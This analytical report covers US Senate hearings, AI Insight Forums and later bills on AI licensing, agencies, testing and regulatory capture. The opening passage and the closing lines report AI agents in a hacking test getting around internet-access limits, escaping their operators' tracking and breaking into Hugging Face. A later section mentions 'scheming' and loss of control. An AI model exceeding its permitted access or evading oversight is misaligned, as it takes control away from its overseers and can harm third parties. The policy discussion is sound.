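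They are much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents had been told to break into computers as part of a hacking test, and their aim appeared to be narrow. Nobody has shown that they could have survived a determined effort to shut them down, or that they had any means of killing people on a large scale. People lost track of these systems for a time but could still switch them off. OpenAI contained the agents, and in September it stopped a training run after another agent got around limits on its internet access.

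The incidents strengthen the case for outside testing and mandatory incident reports, which would be useful even if Ng were right about extinction. They are not enough to justify Bourgon's ban, because the case for it depends on how systems far more capable than these would behave.

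## The dispute over licences and a new AI agency

Outside testing needs somebody with the power to order it. In the Judiciary subcommittee's hearings, senators mostly debated whether to create a new AI agency for this, and they usually assumed that the agency would issue licences. But Congress could have an existing department issue licences, or create an agency that only monitors companies and advises other regulators.

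### What each licence would have required

Altman, Marcus, Bengio and Russell all supported licences, but they disagreed about who or what would need one.

Altman wanted a new agency to license the most capable models, after tests for dangerous abilities and checks by independent experts. Ossoff asked him whether the law should forbid a model from having certain abilities or only forbid people from using those abilities. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record for May, Altman wanted both because he believed in "defense in depth".

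He preferred a threshold based on a model's abilities, but a company could not be sure before training whether it would need a licence. The threshold would therefore work mainly as a rule about release, unless the agency tested models part-way through training. With a threshold based on computing power, a company could tell beforehand, because it knows how much it plans to use.

Marcus compared his version of licensing to the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new medicines. To get a licence, a developer would have to make a "safety case", an argument that a product's benefits outweigh its harms, and qualified outside scientists would review it. Whether a product needed a licence would depend on its number of users. He thought a company could release a product to a million or ten million people and discover the problems before it reached 100 million.

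Like Ng's measure of reach, a limit on users is better suited to preventing bad medical advice, one of the harms that worried Marcus most, than biological weapons. It also has little effect on an open model, since nobody can control how many people copy it.

Bengio wanted to license people and organisations, much as a state licenses doctors, so his rule could cover someone who never trains a model but wants access to a dangerous one. Licence holders would have standard duties to evaluate and reduce possible harm and to allow independent audits. Russell endorsed licensing in his opening statement in July but did not say who would need a licence. He focused on what should happen to companies that broke the rules.

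Amodei's tests before release needed no licence, and a company could train whatever it liked before taking them.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What the developer must do | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Abilities above a threshold, or computing power as a substitute | A new agency | Pass tests for dangerous abilities and independent audits | The agency withdraws the licence |
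| Marcus | Release to a very large number of people | A cabinet-level agency | Make a safety case to outside scientists | The agency recalls the product |
| Bengio | Access to powerful systems | One national agency, working with other countries | Evaluate and reduce harm, and allow audits | The agency restricts systems that pose unacceptable risks |
| Russell | Not specified for licences; a list of forbidden behaviours for recalls | A national agency | Submit to outside testing | The company withdraws the system until it can show the fault will not recur |
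| Amodei | Public release of a new and more powerful model | A new or existing agency | Pass tests by outsiders and government experts | No release, or a recall if a fault appears later |

Blumenthal, who had been attorney general of Connecticut for twenty years, doubted that recalls would work without a strong enforcer. He told the July witnesses that many consumers did nothing when a company recalled a product. His doubt was well founded for open models, but a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers from every user at once.

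A regulator also has to know about a fault before it can order a recall. Blumenthal pointed out that aviation has a system for reporting accidents, while AI companies had no duty to report alarming behaviour by their models. He asked whether Congress should create such a duty. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record for July, Amodei, Bengio and Russell all nodded, and Amodei said he did not see a trade-off with innovation. Congress could have passed a reporting requirement without settling the dispute over licences.

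### Montgomery's objection to an agency

In May, Durbin asked Marcus which part of the government could deal with the dangers he had described. Marcus said several agencies could help, including the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. But he thought there were too many risks, and too much to keep up with, for agencies to act separately under existing law. He wanted a cabinet-level organisation, whose head would rank with the heads of departments such as Defense and Commerce.

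Durbin hoped for a good American agency too, but noted that it would have no power over what developers did abroad. Marcus also wanted an international agency and thought companies might support it. He said that training a model was expensive and that no company would want to train a separate one for each of 190 countries. He admitted that how to create such an agency was "over my pay grade".

Graham asked each witness about creating a national agency. Altman said he would be enthusiastic and Marcus said "absolutely", but Montgomery wanted to build on existing regulators. Asked directly whether there should be an agency, she said, "I don't think so." She was less firm about licences. When asked whether AI tools should need one, she answered, "some of them, potentially, yes".

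Graham could not understand how Montgomery could oppose an agency for "the most transformative technology maybe ever". He compared AI with a nuclear power plant and, a few minutes later, with a ladder, but the two are regulated differently. A nuclear plant needs a licence. A ladder maker does not, though it has to meet safety standards and can be sued if a ladder breaks. Montgomery could have accepted rules like those for ladders, since she had just told Graham that IBM wanted to tie companies' liability to a standard of reasonable care.

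Montgomery explained her objection more clearly to Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat. She did not want Congress to slow action on "real risks right now" while it set up a new body, and existing regulators had said they could already act in their own fields. Coons replied that those regulators were short of resources and lacked many of the legal powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed.

The concession was significant because it meant her plan also depended on Congress passing new laws and finding more money. Her argument about speed was still reasonable, since an existing regulator can open an investigation even with too few experts, whereas a new agency would begin with no staff and no rules.

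Hirono also did not see how a law about uses could separate asking a chatbot for a joke from asking the same chatbot to help with election fraud. The criticism is fair for general-purpose chatbots, whose developers cannot list every use in advance. It is weaker when a business buys an AI system for a particular job, such as sorting job applications, which was the kind of case Montgomery had in mind.

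Booker got Montgomery to soften her position. He reminded her that several federal agencies regulate cars, and asked if she could imagine needing a nimble agency to monitor AI as well. "Oh, absolutely," she said. When he asked whether Congress should start working out the right agency, she talked about giving Congress the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI, but finished with "So, yes."

After that exchange, none of the three witnesses was flatly against an agency. But Booker's example supports Montgomery's original view almost as well as his own, because no single agency is responsible for everything a car can do. The Environmental Protection Agency handles exhaust fumes, and two other agencies handle the safety of cars and trucks.

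### Doubts about money, skill and independence

Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who had sat through the whole May hearing, was convinced that Congress needed an agency because it could not keep up with technology by itself. He cited the commissions that earlier Congresses had created for railroads and Wall Street, then asked the witnesses what might go wrong.

Altman warned of falling behind China and of burdening smaller companies. Marcus agreed and also warned of regulatory capture, in which Congress would appear to act but would only "keep out the little players". Montgomery worried that companies would escape responsibility for harm they were already causing, and said they should answer for it "agency or no agency".

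Blumenthal doubted whether a new agency would be competent. He told the witnesses in May that Congress could create ten new agencies, but companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. He thought government regulation failed five times for every success. By July, however, he had concluded that some kind of agency was necessary. He wanted it to enforce rules and also fund research into defences against dangerous AI, which might help it attract the scientists he thought it would need.

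The witnesses only partly answered him. Russell said that private investment in human-level AI was about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds research across most of the sciences, so he relied on his recall rule to push companies towards safety. Bengio argued that nobody in 2023 could write a law listing every protection needed two or three years later, but an agency could change its rules as it learned. He also thought a single agency would let the United States present one position to other countries.

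In the spoken exchanges at the May and July hearings, no witness suggested how many people an agency would need or what it should cost. Salaries alone would have been a problem, because the agency would have had to compete with OpenAI and Google for the same small group of specialists.

Russell gave the government's do-not-call list as an example of weak enforcement. Companies may not make automated sales calls to people on the list, and he estimated that they break this rule hundreds of billions of times a year, or possibly a trillion. The higher number must be wrong, because it would mean about eight illegal calls a day for every American. But he was right that banning the calls had not stopped them.

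Hawley worried more about an agency's independence than its budget. Agencies "usually get captured" by the interests they regulate, he said in May, and he suggested that Congress instead create a federal right for anyone harmed by AI to sue the companies, including in large group lawsuits. Marcus replied that this would "make a lot of lawyers wealthy" but would be too slow, since a case can take a decade. When Hawley asked if he really thought the courts would be slower than Congress, Marcus said that in some ways he did.

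In July, Blumenthal combined the two ideas, saying that an agency might fall under the industry's influence and that letting private citizens sue would be a good check on it. The witnesses nodded again. His plan would let a person who has lost a job or a loan sue even if the regulator is too friendly with the company, but like other forms of liability, it would do little about a catastrophe.

### The hearing of 12 September

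The subcommittee held its third hearing the day before the first AI Insight Forum. The Senate Judiciary Committee's record lists three witnesses: Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; William Dally, chief scientist at the chip designer NVIDIA; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Blumenthal said in his office's announcement, *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that top executives and leading experts would "help us shape legislation". Anyone worried about regulatory capture could object that two of the three witnesses worked for companies that sold the computing power behind AI.

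By then Blumenthal and Hawley had published a framework that included licences. Smith (2023), in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, welcomed it and told the senators that legislation had a critical role in overseeing AI. His own proposal applied government licensing to a new group, the cloud companies that provide the infrastructure for AI, according to Akin's *Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023), a law firm's summary of the hearing. He also wanted federal contractors to vouch for themselves as a condition of bidding for government work.

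Most start-ups rent computers from a cloud company because they cannot afford their own. The government could require licensed cloud companies to check who their customers are and report very large training runs, so it would learn about a powerful model before anyone had finished it. A few large firms would also be easier to inspect than hundreds of developers. But Microsoft, one of the world's largest cloud companies, had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and the plan could have made it a gatekeeper for start-ups that competed with OpenAI.

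Dally was much less worried. PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI*, a business news report on the hearing, quotes him as saying that "uncontrollable general AI is science fiction" because humans create the models underneath it. His reason does not support his conclusion, since creating ChatGPT did not mean that people understood it.

Dally also argued that no country or company controlled a chokepoint in the development of AI. If he was right, a strict American licence might send developers abroad. But his employer designed most of the chips that companies used to train leading models, and since 2022 the United States had restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China. Altman, Amodei and Bourgon had treated chips as something governments could control. Dally may be right over a long period, because a determined country might eventually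 make its own chips, but the evidence was against him for a licence that had to work within a few years.

Hartzog took a different position from both executives. He regarded transparency, work on bias and statements of ethical principles as half measures unless the law also imposed firm duties on companies and banned some designs and uses. A licensing agency could also be a half measure if it required many audits but never refused an applicant, because a licence would then show only that a company had completed the paperwork.

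### How the rules would apply to a start-up and a bank

Two imaginary cases illustrate the disagreement. In the first, a start-up with fifty employees rents enough computing power to train one of the most capable models in the world. By the end of training, the model can explain how to make a dangerous virus. In the second, a bank scores loan applications with a model small enough to train on an office computer. Among people with the same income and debts, the bank approves 70 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants.

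The start-up needs a capability licence. It must get the licence before training begins if Congress sets the threshold by computing power, and probably before release if Congress sets it by the model's abilities. Either way, the agency can test what information the model can give about viruses and refuse the licence. The bank needs no licence because its model can only score loans.

**Tests before release** also apply to the start-up, but later. The start-up can finish training without anyone's permission, and during that time a thief could copy the model or the model could behave in ways its developers did not expect. The rule does not cover the bank because its model is not especially powerful and is never released to the public. Amodei told Hawley that a testing system could begin with one danger and grow to cover many others, so Congress might eventually add discrimination. It would also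 have to extend the rule to small models that companies use privately in order to cover this bank.

Under **precision regulation**, a regulator would almost certainly class the bank's lending as a high-risk use, so the bank would have to test its model for bias and attest that it had done so. Montgomery pointed out in May that a company that discriminates in granting credit is already responsible, whether it relied on a person or an AI tool. But the rule would require almost nothing of the start-up during training. If a hospital later buys the model, the hospital's use may need an assessment, but a terrorist using the same model would ignore that requirement.

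**The mandatory impact assessment** that Hewitt and Haven wanted is tougher on the bank. The bank has to check for discrimination before and after it introduces the model, and under Haven's version it may have to abandon the model if the results are bad. The start-up might also have to file an assessment, since both Hewitt and Haven wanted duties for developers. If the assessment covered only discrimination, though, a start-up model that explained the virus to every user could still pass, because it would treat them all equally.

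| Rule | Start-up with a very capable model | Bank with a small loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability licence | Caught before training or release | Missed |
| Tests before release | Caught before release, but not during training | Missed |
| Precision regulation | Missed until somebody puts the model to a high-risk use | Caught, with the bank testing itself |
| Mandatory impact assessment | Perhaps caught, but the assessment may miss the virus | Caught before and after use |

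Altman and Graham were thinking mainly of companies like the start-up, and Montgomery of companies like the bank. Montgomery could correctly say that a licence for powerful models would do nothing for the rejected applicants, and Altman that an assessment of lending would do nothing about the virus, but neither limitation is a reason to reject the rule.

The rules also overlap very little, so most companies would face only one of them. The main exception would be a bank that built its loan system on the start-up's model. The start-up would then be responsible for the information about viruses that its model could provide, and the bank for whether it lent fairly. If the model caused the unfair decisions, Surman's idea of shared liability would cover both companies.

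### Whether licences would protect the largest companies

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the firms it is meant to restrain. Hawley feared that the industry would control the agency. Marcus and Ng were more concerned that large companies would use the rules against their competitors. Marcus supported licences despite this concern.

A licence can protect large companies even if the agency is honest, because much of the cost of getting one is the same for every applicant. Suppose lawyers, tests and audits cost $5 million and a decision takes six months. A company like OpenAI could easily pay that and keep selling its existing models while it waited. A start-up with $20 million would spend a quarter of its money on the application, and might spend much of the rest on salaries before it had anything to sell.

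Honest officials would also need technical advice, and many of the people able to give it would work for the largest developers. A company could benefit from this without bribing anyone, by recommending tests that it already runs and that its own models already pass.

A high threshold for requiring a licence would remove much of the problem. In July, Bengio estimated that training a large model cost about $100 million. A company that can spend that much can probably afford another $5 million for a licence, and the many start-ups with far less money would fall well below the threshold. Altman had wanted something like this.

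However, Altman had told Ossoff that the limit on computing power would have to fall over time, which would bring smaller companies under the licensing rules. A threshold based on abilities could reach them even sooner because, as Bengio told Blumenthal, somebody can very cheaply adapt a large model that its developer has made public. A company with ten employees might then need a licence without ever having had $100 million. Congress would have to decide whether to exempt such companies. An exemption would spare small businesses but leave dangerous models in more hands.

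Even a very high threshold would affect competition among the richest firms. The leading companies would have experience of the process and perhaps a good relationship with the agency, which a well-funded newcomer would lack. Booker was worried about how few companies controlled the technology, and licensing could concentrate control further even if it harmed no small start-ups.

None of this shows why Altman asked for licences. The request by itself is poor evidence of motive, because a company that sincerely feared a catastrophe would make it, and so would one that wanted to keep out competitors. His wish to spare small firms counts slightly against the crudest version of the theory that he wanted to shut out rivals, though OpenAI's most serious rivals were not small.

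OpenAI's later opposition to government approval before release does not show whether it had asked for licences because it feared disaster or because it wanted to stop its competitors. Either motive would have been a reason to keep asking. Bengio and Russell also supported licences, and neither was selling a model that a licence would protect.

Investors in start-ups also had a financial reason to oppose licences, but that does not make their prediction about competition wrong.

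People who attended the eighth forum said the participants quickly dismissed the theory that talk of catastrophe was an attempt at regulatory capture. But Ng and Casado were both there, and in their written statements Ng had made a similar accusation against large companies and Casado had dismissed the warnings. They may not have pressed the point in a short meeting, or they may have done so and found that few people agreed.

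The claim that companies had invented the danger was easier to dismiss than the claim that licences would help them. Bourgon and Bengio, who were sitting at the same table, had been arguing that AI was dangerous and had no product to protect. But a licence could shield OpenAI from competition even if everyone who proposed it was sincere. Senators could have reduced that effect by setting fees in proportion to a company's revenue and giving the agency a deadline for each decision.

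## What senators took up from the testimony

By most measures, senators paid little attention to catastrophic risk in 2023. Few attended the forum on the subject, and few asked about it at hearings. But Blumenthal spoke of human extinction in July, and he and Hawley addressed loss of control in a 2025 bill. The testimony may not have changed anyone's mind, because several senators wanted new rules or a new agency before they heard any of it.

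### Attendance

| Session in 2023 | Senators present |
|---|---|
| Judiciary hearing, 16 May | 13 |
| Judiciary hearing, 25 July | 5 |
| Forum 1, opening discussion | More than 65 |
| Forum 7, transparency and copyright | 5 besides the hosts |
| Forum 8, risk and doomsday scenarios | 2 besides the hosts |
| Forum 9, national security | 5 besides the hosts |

The low attendance at the eighth forum, on doomsday scenarios, is weak evidence that senators cared little about the subject. Six senators came, compared with about nine at each of the forums before and after it, according to Miller, and scheduling conflicts could easily explain that difference. The first forum drew more than 65, but it was unusual because the series was new and Musk, Zuckerberg and Gates were there.

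A senator who stayed for five minutes also counts the same in the figures as one who stayed to the end. In May, Padilla went back and forth between Altman's hearing and another committee's hearing on AI. In July, Blumenthal said many senators were flying back to Washington that day and that he had landed less than an hour earlier. Staff can also listen for an absent senator, and guests and congressional staff made the room more crowded than usual at the eighth forum.

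Attendance also did not predict which senators would act. Blumenthal, Hawley and four other senators later proposed rules for AI systems capable of causing mass deaths, but Miller lists none of the six as attending the eighth forum.

### What senators asked in May

All thirteen senators at the May hearing asked questions, but only Kennedy, in his "berserk wing" question, asked the witnesses to plan for AI killing everyone. Most of the others asked about harms that voters might soon notice. Klobuchar's staff had asked ChatGPT to write a post about long lines at a polling place in Minnesota, and the post directed voters to an invented address. Blackburn asked who would own a song written in the style of Garth Brooks. Ossoff asked whether police might seek a search warrant based on a model's prediction of someone's behaviour, and Padilla asked how well the systems worked in languages other than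 English.

Graham came closer to the safety researchers' concerns when he asked whether AI could let a drone choose its own target. Altman said, "I think we shouldn't allow that." Graham asked again whether it could be done, and Altman said, "Sure."

Near the end, Hawley read out a list he had kept of AI's potential harms: lost jobs, invaded privacy, manipulated behaviour and opinions, and damaged elections. He asked, "Did I miss anything?" but moved on to the pause letter before anyone could answer. The list omitted biological weapons and loss of control, both of which Altman had mentioned. A few minutes earlier, Marcus had pointed out that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk", though he did not think AI had reached that point.

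The companies' request for regulation surprised Durbin more than their warnings did. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, he said many senators had built careers on the belief that the economy does best when government gets out of the way. He said he was instead hearing "stop me before I innovate again". Blumenthal had often heard industries support rules in general and then oppose every actual rule, but he thought these witnesses were sincere.

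Durbin then turned to social media. Congress had protected online platforms from many lawsuits through a law called Section 230, and he was unhappy with the result. Blumenthal, Graham, Coons and Booker also said Congress had failed to control social media and should not repeat the mistake. In July, all four senators who spoke made a similar comparison, though only Blumenthal mentioned extinction.

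The comparison gave senators a reason to act early even if they did not believe in superintelligence. But it also made AI seem like a familiar problem, in which companies release a product too soon and Congress is slow to address the harm. Bengio and Russell were warning about systems whose damage might be impossible to repair.

The senators were least receptive to a pause. Blumenthal compared it to "sticking our head in the sand" while foreign rivals moved ahead. Booker said no one had the power to enforce one, and Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, agreed that it was unrealistic. Hawley was more open and asked Montgomery whether a pause would help people develop safety standards. In July, Blumenthal again said a pause would not happen, and he compared the AI industry to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement.

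### What senators asked on 25 July

The July hearing is a better test of senators' interest because all three witnesses had just warned of catastrophe. The table below counts consecutive questions on the same subject as one question. It includes requests for the witnesses' agreement but leaves out rhetorical questions and Blumenthal's final invitation to add comments.

| Subject | Blumenthal | Hawley | Klobuchar | Blackburn | Total |
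|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Biological dangers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Elections | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Jobs, pay and working conditions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Corporate power | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| China and other foreign rivals | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Other subjects | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | **8** | **5** | **4** | **3** | **20** |

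Ossoff was present but asked no questions. Three of the twenty questions were about extinction, loss of control or biological dangers, and Blumenthal asked all three. He also asked whether companies should have to report alarming incidents and whether it was safe to release open models. Both subjects involve present harms as well as catastrophic ones. If those two questions count as being about catastrophe, the total rises to five, all from Blumenthal.

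Blumenthal called the witnesses' warnings "a siren blaring for everyone to hear", but his first question was about immediate threats to the 2024 election. He explained that nothing was better than an election "to focus the attention of Congress". Amodei, who had warned about biological attacks in his opening statement, answered by discussing fake images and labels for AI-generated content.

Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic. Amodei did not remember its exact size but agreed that press reports of $300 million and at least 10 percent sounded broadly correct. Hawley then asked whether Google might build Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, into its search engine. Amodei knew of nothing like that under way but could not speak for the future. He also said Anthropic trained Claude on written principles. Hawley thought that what counts as ethical depends on who owns the technology, and he asked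 whether the principles barred Claude from helping huge companies make a profit.

Later, Hawley asked Amodei about chips made in Taiwan and about workers in Kenya who had filtered violent and sexual text for OpenAI. He read out a newspaper report that the workers had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour on average, while OpenAI said it had thought they were getting more than $12.

The other two senators also concentrated on issues they already worked on. Klobuchar, who chaired the committee that handles election law, raised elections, though she acknowledged that they were "not as much our focus today". Blackburn, whose state, Tennessee, is the centre of country music, described how the singer Martina McBride had to refresh Spotify's suggestions thirteen times before it offered her a song by a woman.

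These choices don't show that either senator rejected the warnings. A senator with seven minutes may reasonably use them on a bill she is already writing, and Klobuchar had one on AI in political advertisements. The tally also leaves out broad questions that let the witnesses return to catastrophe. When Hawley asked for their most important recommendations, for example, Amodei had the chance to return to biological dangers.

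### How Blumenthal's warnings changed

Blumenthal spoke of lost jobs in May and added human extinction in July, when he said the dangers were "not just extinction but loss of jobs". He also spoke of an AI system that might start a nuclear war in response to an attack that had never happened.

He asked his main question about loss of control in the second round. He imagined a superhuman AI that decided by itself to develop a pandemic virus, to stop Joe Biden from remaining president, or to poison Washington's water supply. He asked whether people could develop countermeasures and whether a new agency should work on them. All three witnesses supported research on countermeasures.

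But Blumenthal was wrong to say that all three witnesses agreed superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Amodei had given two to three years for the misuse of AI in biology and thought truly autonomous systems would probably take longer. Bengio replied that there was a lot of uncertainty and that it might take "a couple of decades". Blumenthal had overstated what the witnesses believed by combining the shortest timeline with the most frightening danger.

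His support for licensing was more specific. At the start of the July hearing he listed possible rules, putting licences for high-risk AI development first, followed by independent testing and legal limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare. He had named none of these in his May opening, when he asked for transparency, limits on use and legal liability. Several things could have influenced him. Before the July hearing he had read the witnesses' written testimony and talked with Amodei about how Anthropic tested its models, and people in Connecticut had told him that AI was "scary".

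Blumenthal credited testimony for one bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. He said he and Hawley had introduced it "based on that feedback" from earlier witnesses, who said the legal protection for online platforms should not cover AI. The witnesses may have encouraged them, but both senators already wanted something similar. Blumenthal had wanted to abolish Section 230 for about fifteen years, and Hawley had proposed at the May hearing that people be allowed to sue AI companies. In December 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill without a vote, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected.

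Welch told the May witnesses that he had concluded Congress needed to create an agency, but he had already proposed a digital commission in 2022, as a member of the House.

### Three accounts of the same hearing

The senators' offices gave quite different impressions of the July hearing. Senator Blumenthal's office issued a release, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, that puts the section on elections first and "Autonomous & Rogue AI" second. He had asked about them in that order, so it is weak evidence of his priorities. The release also quotes his scenarios about a virus and poisoned water.

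*Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office, covers the influence of large technology companies, the supply of chips and the movement of jobs overseas. It does not mention extinction, licensing or biological weapons. It quotes Hawley's priorities for legislation as "workers, kids, consumers, and national security". During the hearing, Hawley also used the word "nightmare" to describe a world in which one, two or three companies controlled AI.

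The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) gives the opposite impression. The group, which campaigned for AI safety laws, praised the "substantive discussion of existential risks from AI." It quoted Blumenthal five times, nearly always on severe dangers or the need for an agency, and Hawley twice, on corporate profits and whether the Senate would act. It did not quote Klobuchar or Blackburn, though it did mention that the hearing had covered other subjects.

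All three accounts are accurate but selective. The full record supports the Center for AI Policy's description of Blumenthal and the witnesses, but not its description of the senators as a group.

### What the forum hosts concluded

Schumer mentioned catastrophe from the first forum on. In the transcript published by Senate Democrats, he told reporters that government guardrails should deal with bias, jobs and "even some of the more doomsday scenarios". He also said one participant had asked for $32 billion for innovation. He did not name that participant or the people who had raised the doomsday scenarios.

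Schumer was more specific when he closed the eighth forum, listing four points that he thought everyone could accept. AI brought both benefits and risks. Open-source competition might improve safety. Congress had to "create and enforce guardrails" against both short-term and long-term risks. Research on alignment was "key to decreasing existential risk", and the federal government had to help it happen quickly in the United States.

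Schumer's closing words were firmer than his question that morning, when he asked what guardrails, "if any", the country needed. But he did not say what the guardrails should be or mention licences or an agency. Alignment research was the easiest of the safety researchers' requests for him to accept, because Congress can fund it without restricting any company. The participants probably did not all agree on the guardrails, either. Casado had told the forum in writing that overbearing regulation was unnecessary, and Schumer appears to have written at least part of his text in advance.

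After the forum, Schumer confirmed that participants had discussed p(doom) but would not give his own figure, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*.

Rounds said the hosts were considering "five or six" bills but refused to name any, because he worried that committees would be less willing to work on them if the hosts showed "pride of ownership". His reason is plausible, but without the names nobody can check whether any of the bills dealt with catastrophic risk. Rounds was not worried about falling behind Europe, which was about to finish its own AI law. He expected European rules to drive developers to the United States, and he did not want U.S. rules to drive them to American adversaries.

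The senators hosting the forums agreed more easily on military spending. After the ninth forum, Schumer said there was agreement that the government should invest more in AI for defence. Karp of Palantir told Axios that AI should take up 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget.

Lazzaro reported that Young, speaking before the seventh forum, was "frankly a little surprised" by how little disagreement there had been about the role of government. People can easily agree on a role for government when nobody has to choose between requiring licences and funding research. In his closing remarks at the last forum, Schumer called comprehensive legislation "exceedingly ambitious" and warned that it might not be able to deal with every issue.

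### Four proposals compared

Senators' later proposals are better evidence of what they had accepted, because they had to decide what to include.

| Subject | Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, September 2023 | Romney and colleagues' framework, April 2024 | Schumer group's roadmap, May 2024 | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction and loss of control | Not addressed directly | Only misuse for weapons and cyberattacks | Study the likelihood and dangers of AGI | Assess loss of control and threats to humanity's existence |
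| Licensing | Licences from an independent body | A licence before release of the largest models | None; committees to consider when tests should be compulsory | No release without taking part in a federal testing programme |
| Labour | The body reports on employment | Not covered | Training, and consultation with unions and others | Damage to labour markets counts as a harm |
| Civil rights | A right to sue, and human review of important decisions | Not covered | Apply existing law and close gaps | Erosion of civil liberties counts as a harm |

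Blumenthal and Hawley's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) combined ideas from several groups of witnesses. Developers of advanced general-purpose models would need licences, as Altman had proposed, and so would developers of systems for risky uses such as face recognition. Licence holders would have to test their models before release and report serious incidents. Both senators had worried that industry would capture the new agency, so they included rules against conflicts of interest there. Victims could sue over violations of civil rights or privacy.

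Most of the framework's rules would have applied whether or not the senators thought extinction was likely. This probably helped Hawley support it, because he could treat licences as a check on powerful companies, while Blumenthal also saw them as protection against AI that escaped control. But the licensing plan never became law.

Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, wrote a much narrower proposal with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King. Their *Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks* (2024) covered the use of AI in biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. Companies selling large amounts of computing power would have to report on their customers. A developer would have to notify the government when it began work on one of the largest models, protect the model from theft, and get a licence before releasing it. The kind of licence would depend on how much risk remained, so the government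 could allow limited access to a model but forbid the developer to publish it.

The framework covered models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or arithmetic steps. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 took about a fifth of that, so the licence would have applied only to larger models. Blumenthal and Hawley had named GPT-4 as an example of a model that should need a licence. The narrower rule would have exempted most companies, but it did not protect workers under surveillance or tenants rejected by an algorithm. It also did not address Bengio's concern that an AI system might cause a disaster without a human attacker.

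In December 2024, Romney and his colleagues turned their ideas into a bill, joined by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat who had attended the ninth forum. Congress did not pass it before the session ended, and Romney retired.

### The Senate roadmap and its critics

Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young published their conclusions in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked for at least $32 billion a year for civilian AI research and development. Schumer had heard this figure at the first forum, but a national commission on AI had already recommended it in 2021. Eric Schmidt, who chaired the commission, was a guest at that forum.

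The forums' hosts left most decisions about regulation to the committees. They wanted committees to support better tests for powerful models and to work out when the government should require testing before release. They also asked for a clearer definition of AGI and an assessment of how likely it was and how much danger it would bring. Their approach was much closer to that of Omaar and Ng, who had told the eighth forum that policymakers needed better definitions and estimates, than to Bourgon's call for a ban on smarter-than-human AI.

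The hosts also supported worker training, consultation with unions and a national privacy law, and said civil-rights law should apply to AI. Consultation is weaker than the bargaining rights that Castillo and Claude Cummings had requested, because an employer can consult a union and then ignore its advice.

AI Now and other organisations critical of the industry objected in a shadow report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), that the hosts had prioritised the industry and offered too few enforceable rules to protect the public. The criticism was fair, since the hosts named a sum for research but rarely said exactly what a company would have to do. The hosts could reply that they had always promised to leave the bills to the committees. In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill, with Young among its sponsors, to make the government's AI Safety Institute permanent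 in law. The institute's tests would have been voluntary, and Congress did not pass that bill either.

### The 2025 risk-evaluation bill

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to catastrophic risk in September 2025, when they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require the Department of Energy to run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer that released such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

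The senators' list of dangers went far beyond the one Hawley had read out in 2023. It included loss of control and "scheming", in which an AI system deceives people or hides what it is doing. The department would also help Congress judge whether AI might escape human control or threaten humanity's existence. If superintelligence seemed likely, officials would have to suggest ways to prevent or manage it, possibly including nationalisation.

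This came closer than anything else in the four proposals to what Bengio, Russell and Bourgon had described. It also resembled Amodei's request for tests before release. The bill would require companies to take part in the testing and hand over information, but it was less clear that the government could keep a model off the market because of bad results. The senators put off part of the decision about licensing by requiring the department to propose a permanent system to Congress later.

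The new bill came more than two years after the 2023 testimony, and AI systems had become much more capable by then, so it is not evidence that the testimony had persuaded Hawley. The bill also covered his older concerns, since it counted damage to competition and labour markets as harms.

Blackburn also kept her priorities. She had asked the July 2023 witnesses about musicians and had spoken about children's safety online. In 2025 she led the effort to remove a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI, saying it could let large technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it.

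### The federal position in late 2026

By early October 2026, Congress had still not passed a law requiring licences or safety tests for the most powerful AI models. On 29 September, President Donald Trump signed a White House accord on "super intelligence" with six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and NDTV Profit, the accord calls for internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary and has no legal force.

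Altman and Amodei had both asked senators in 2023 for outside checks required by law. Under the accord, however, a company can stop cooperating without breaking any law. Hawley, meanwhile, used an existing Senate power that September to open an investigation into how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.
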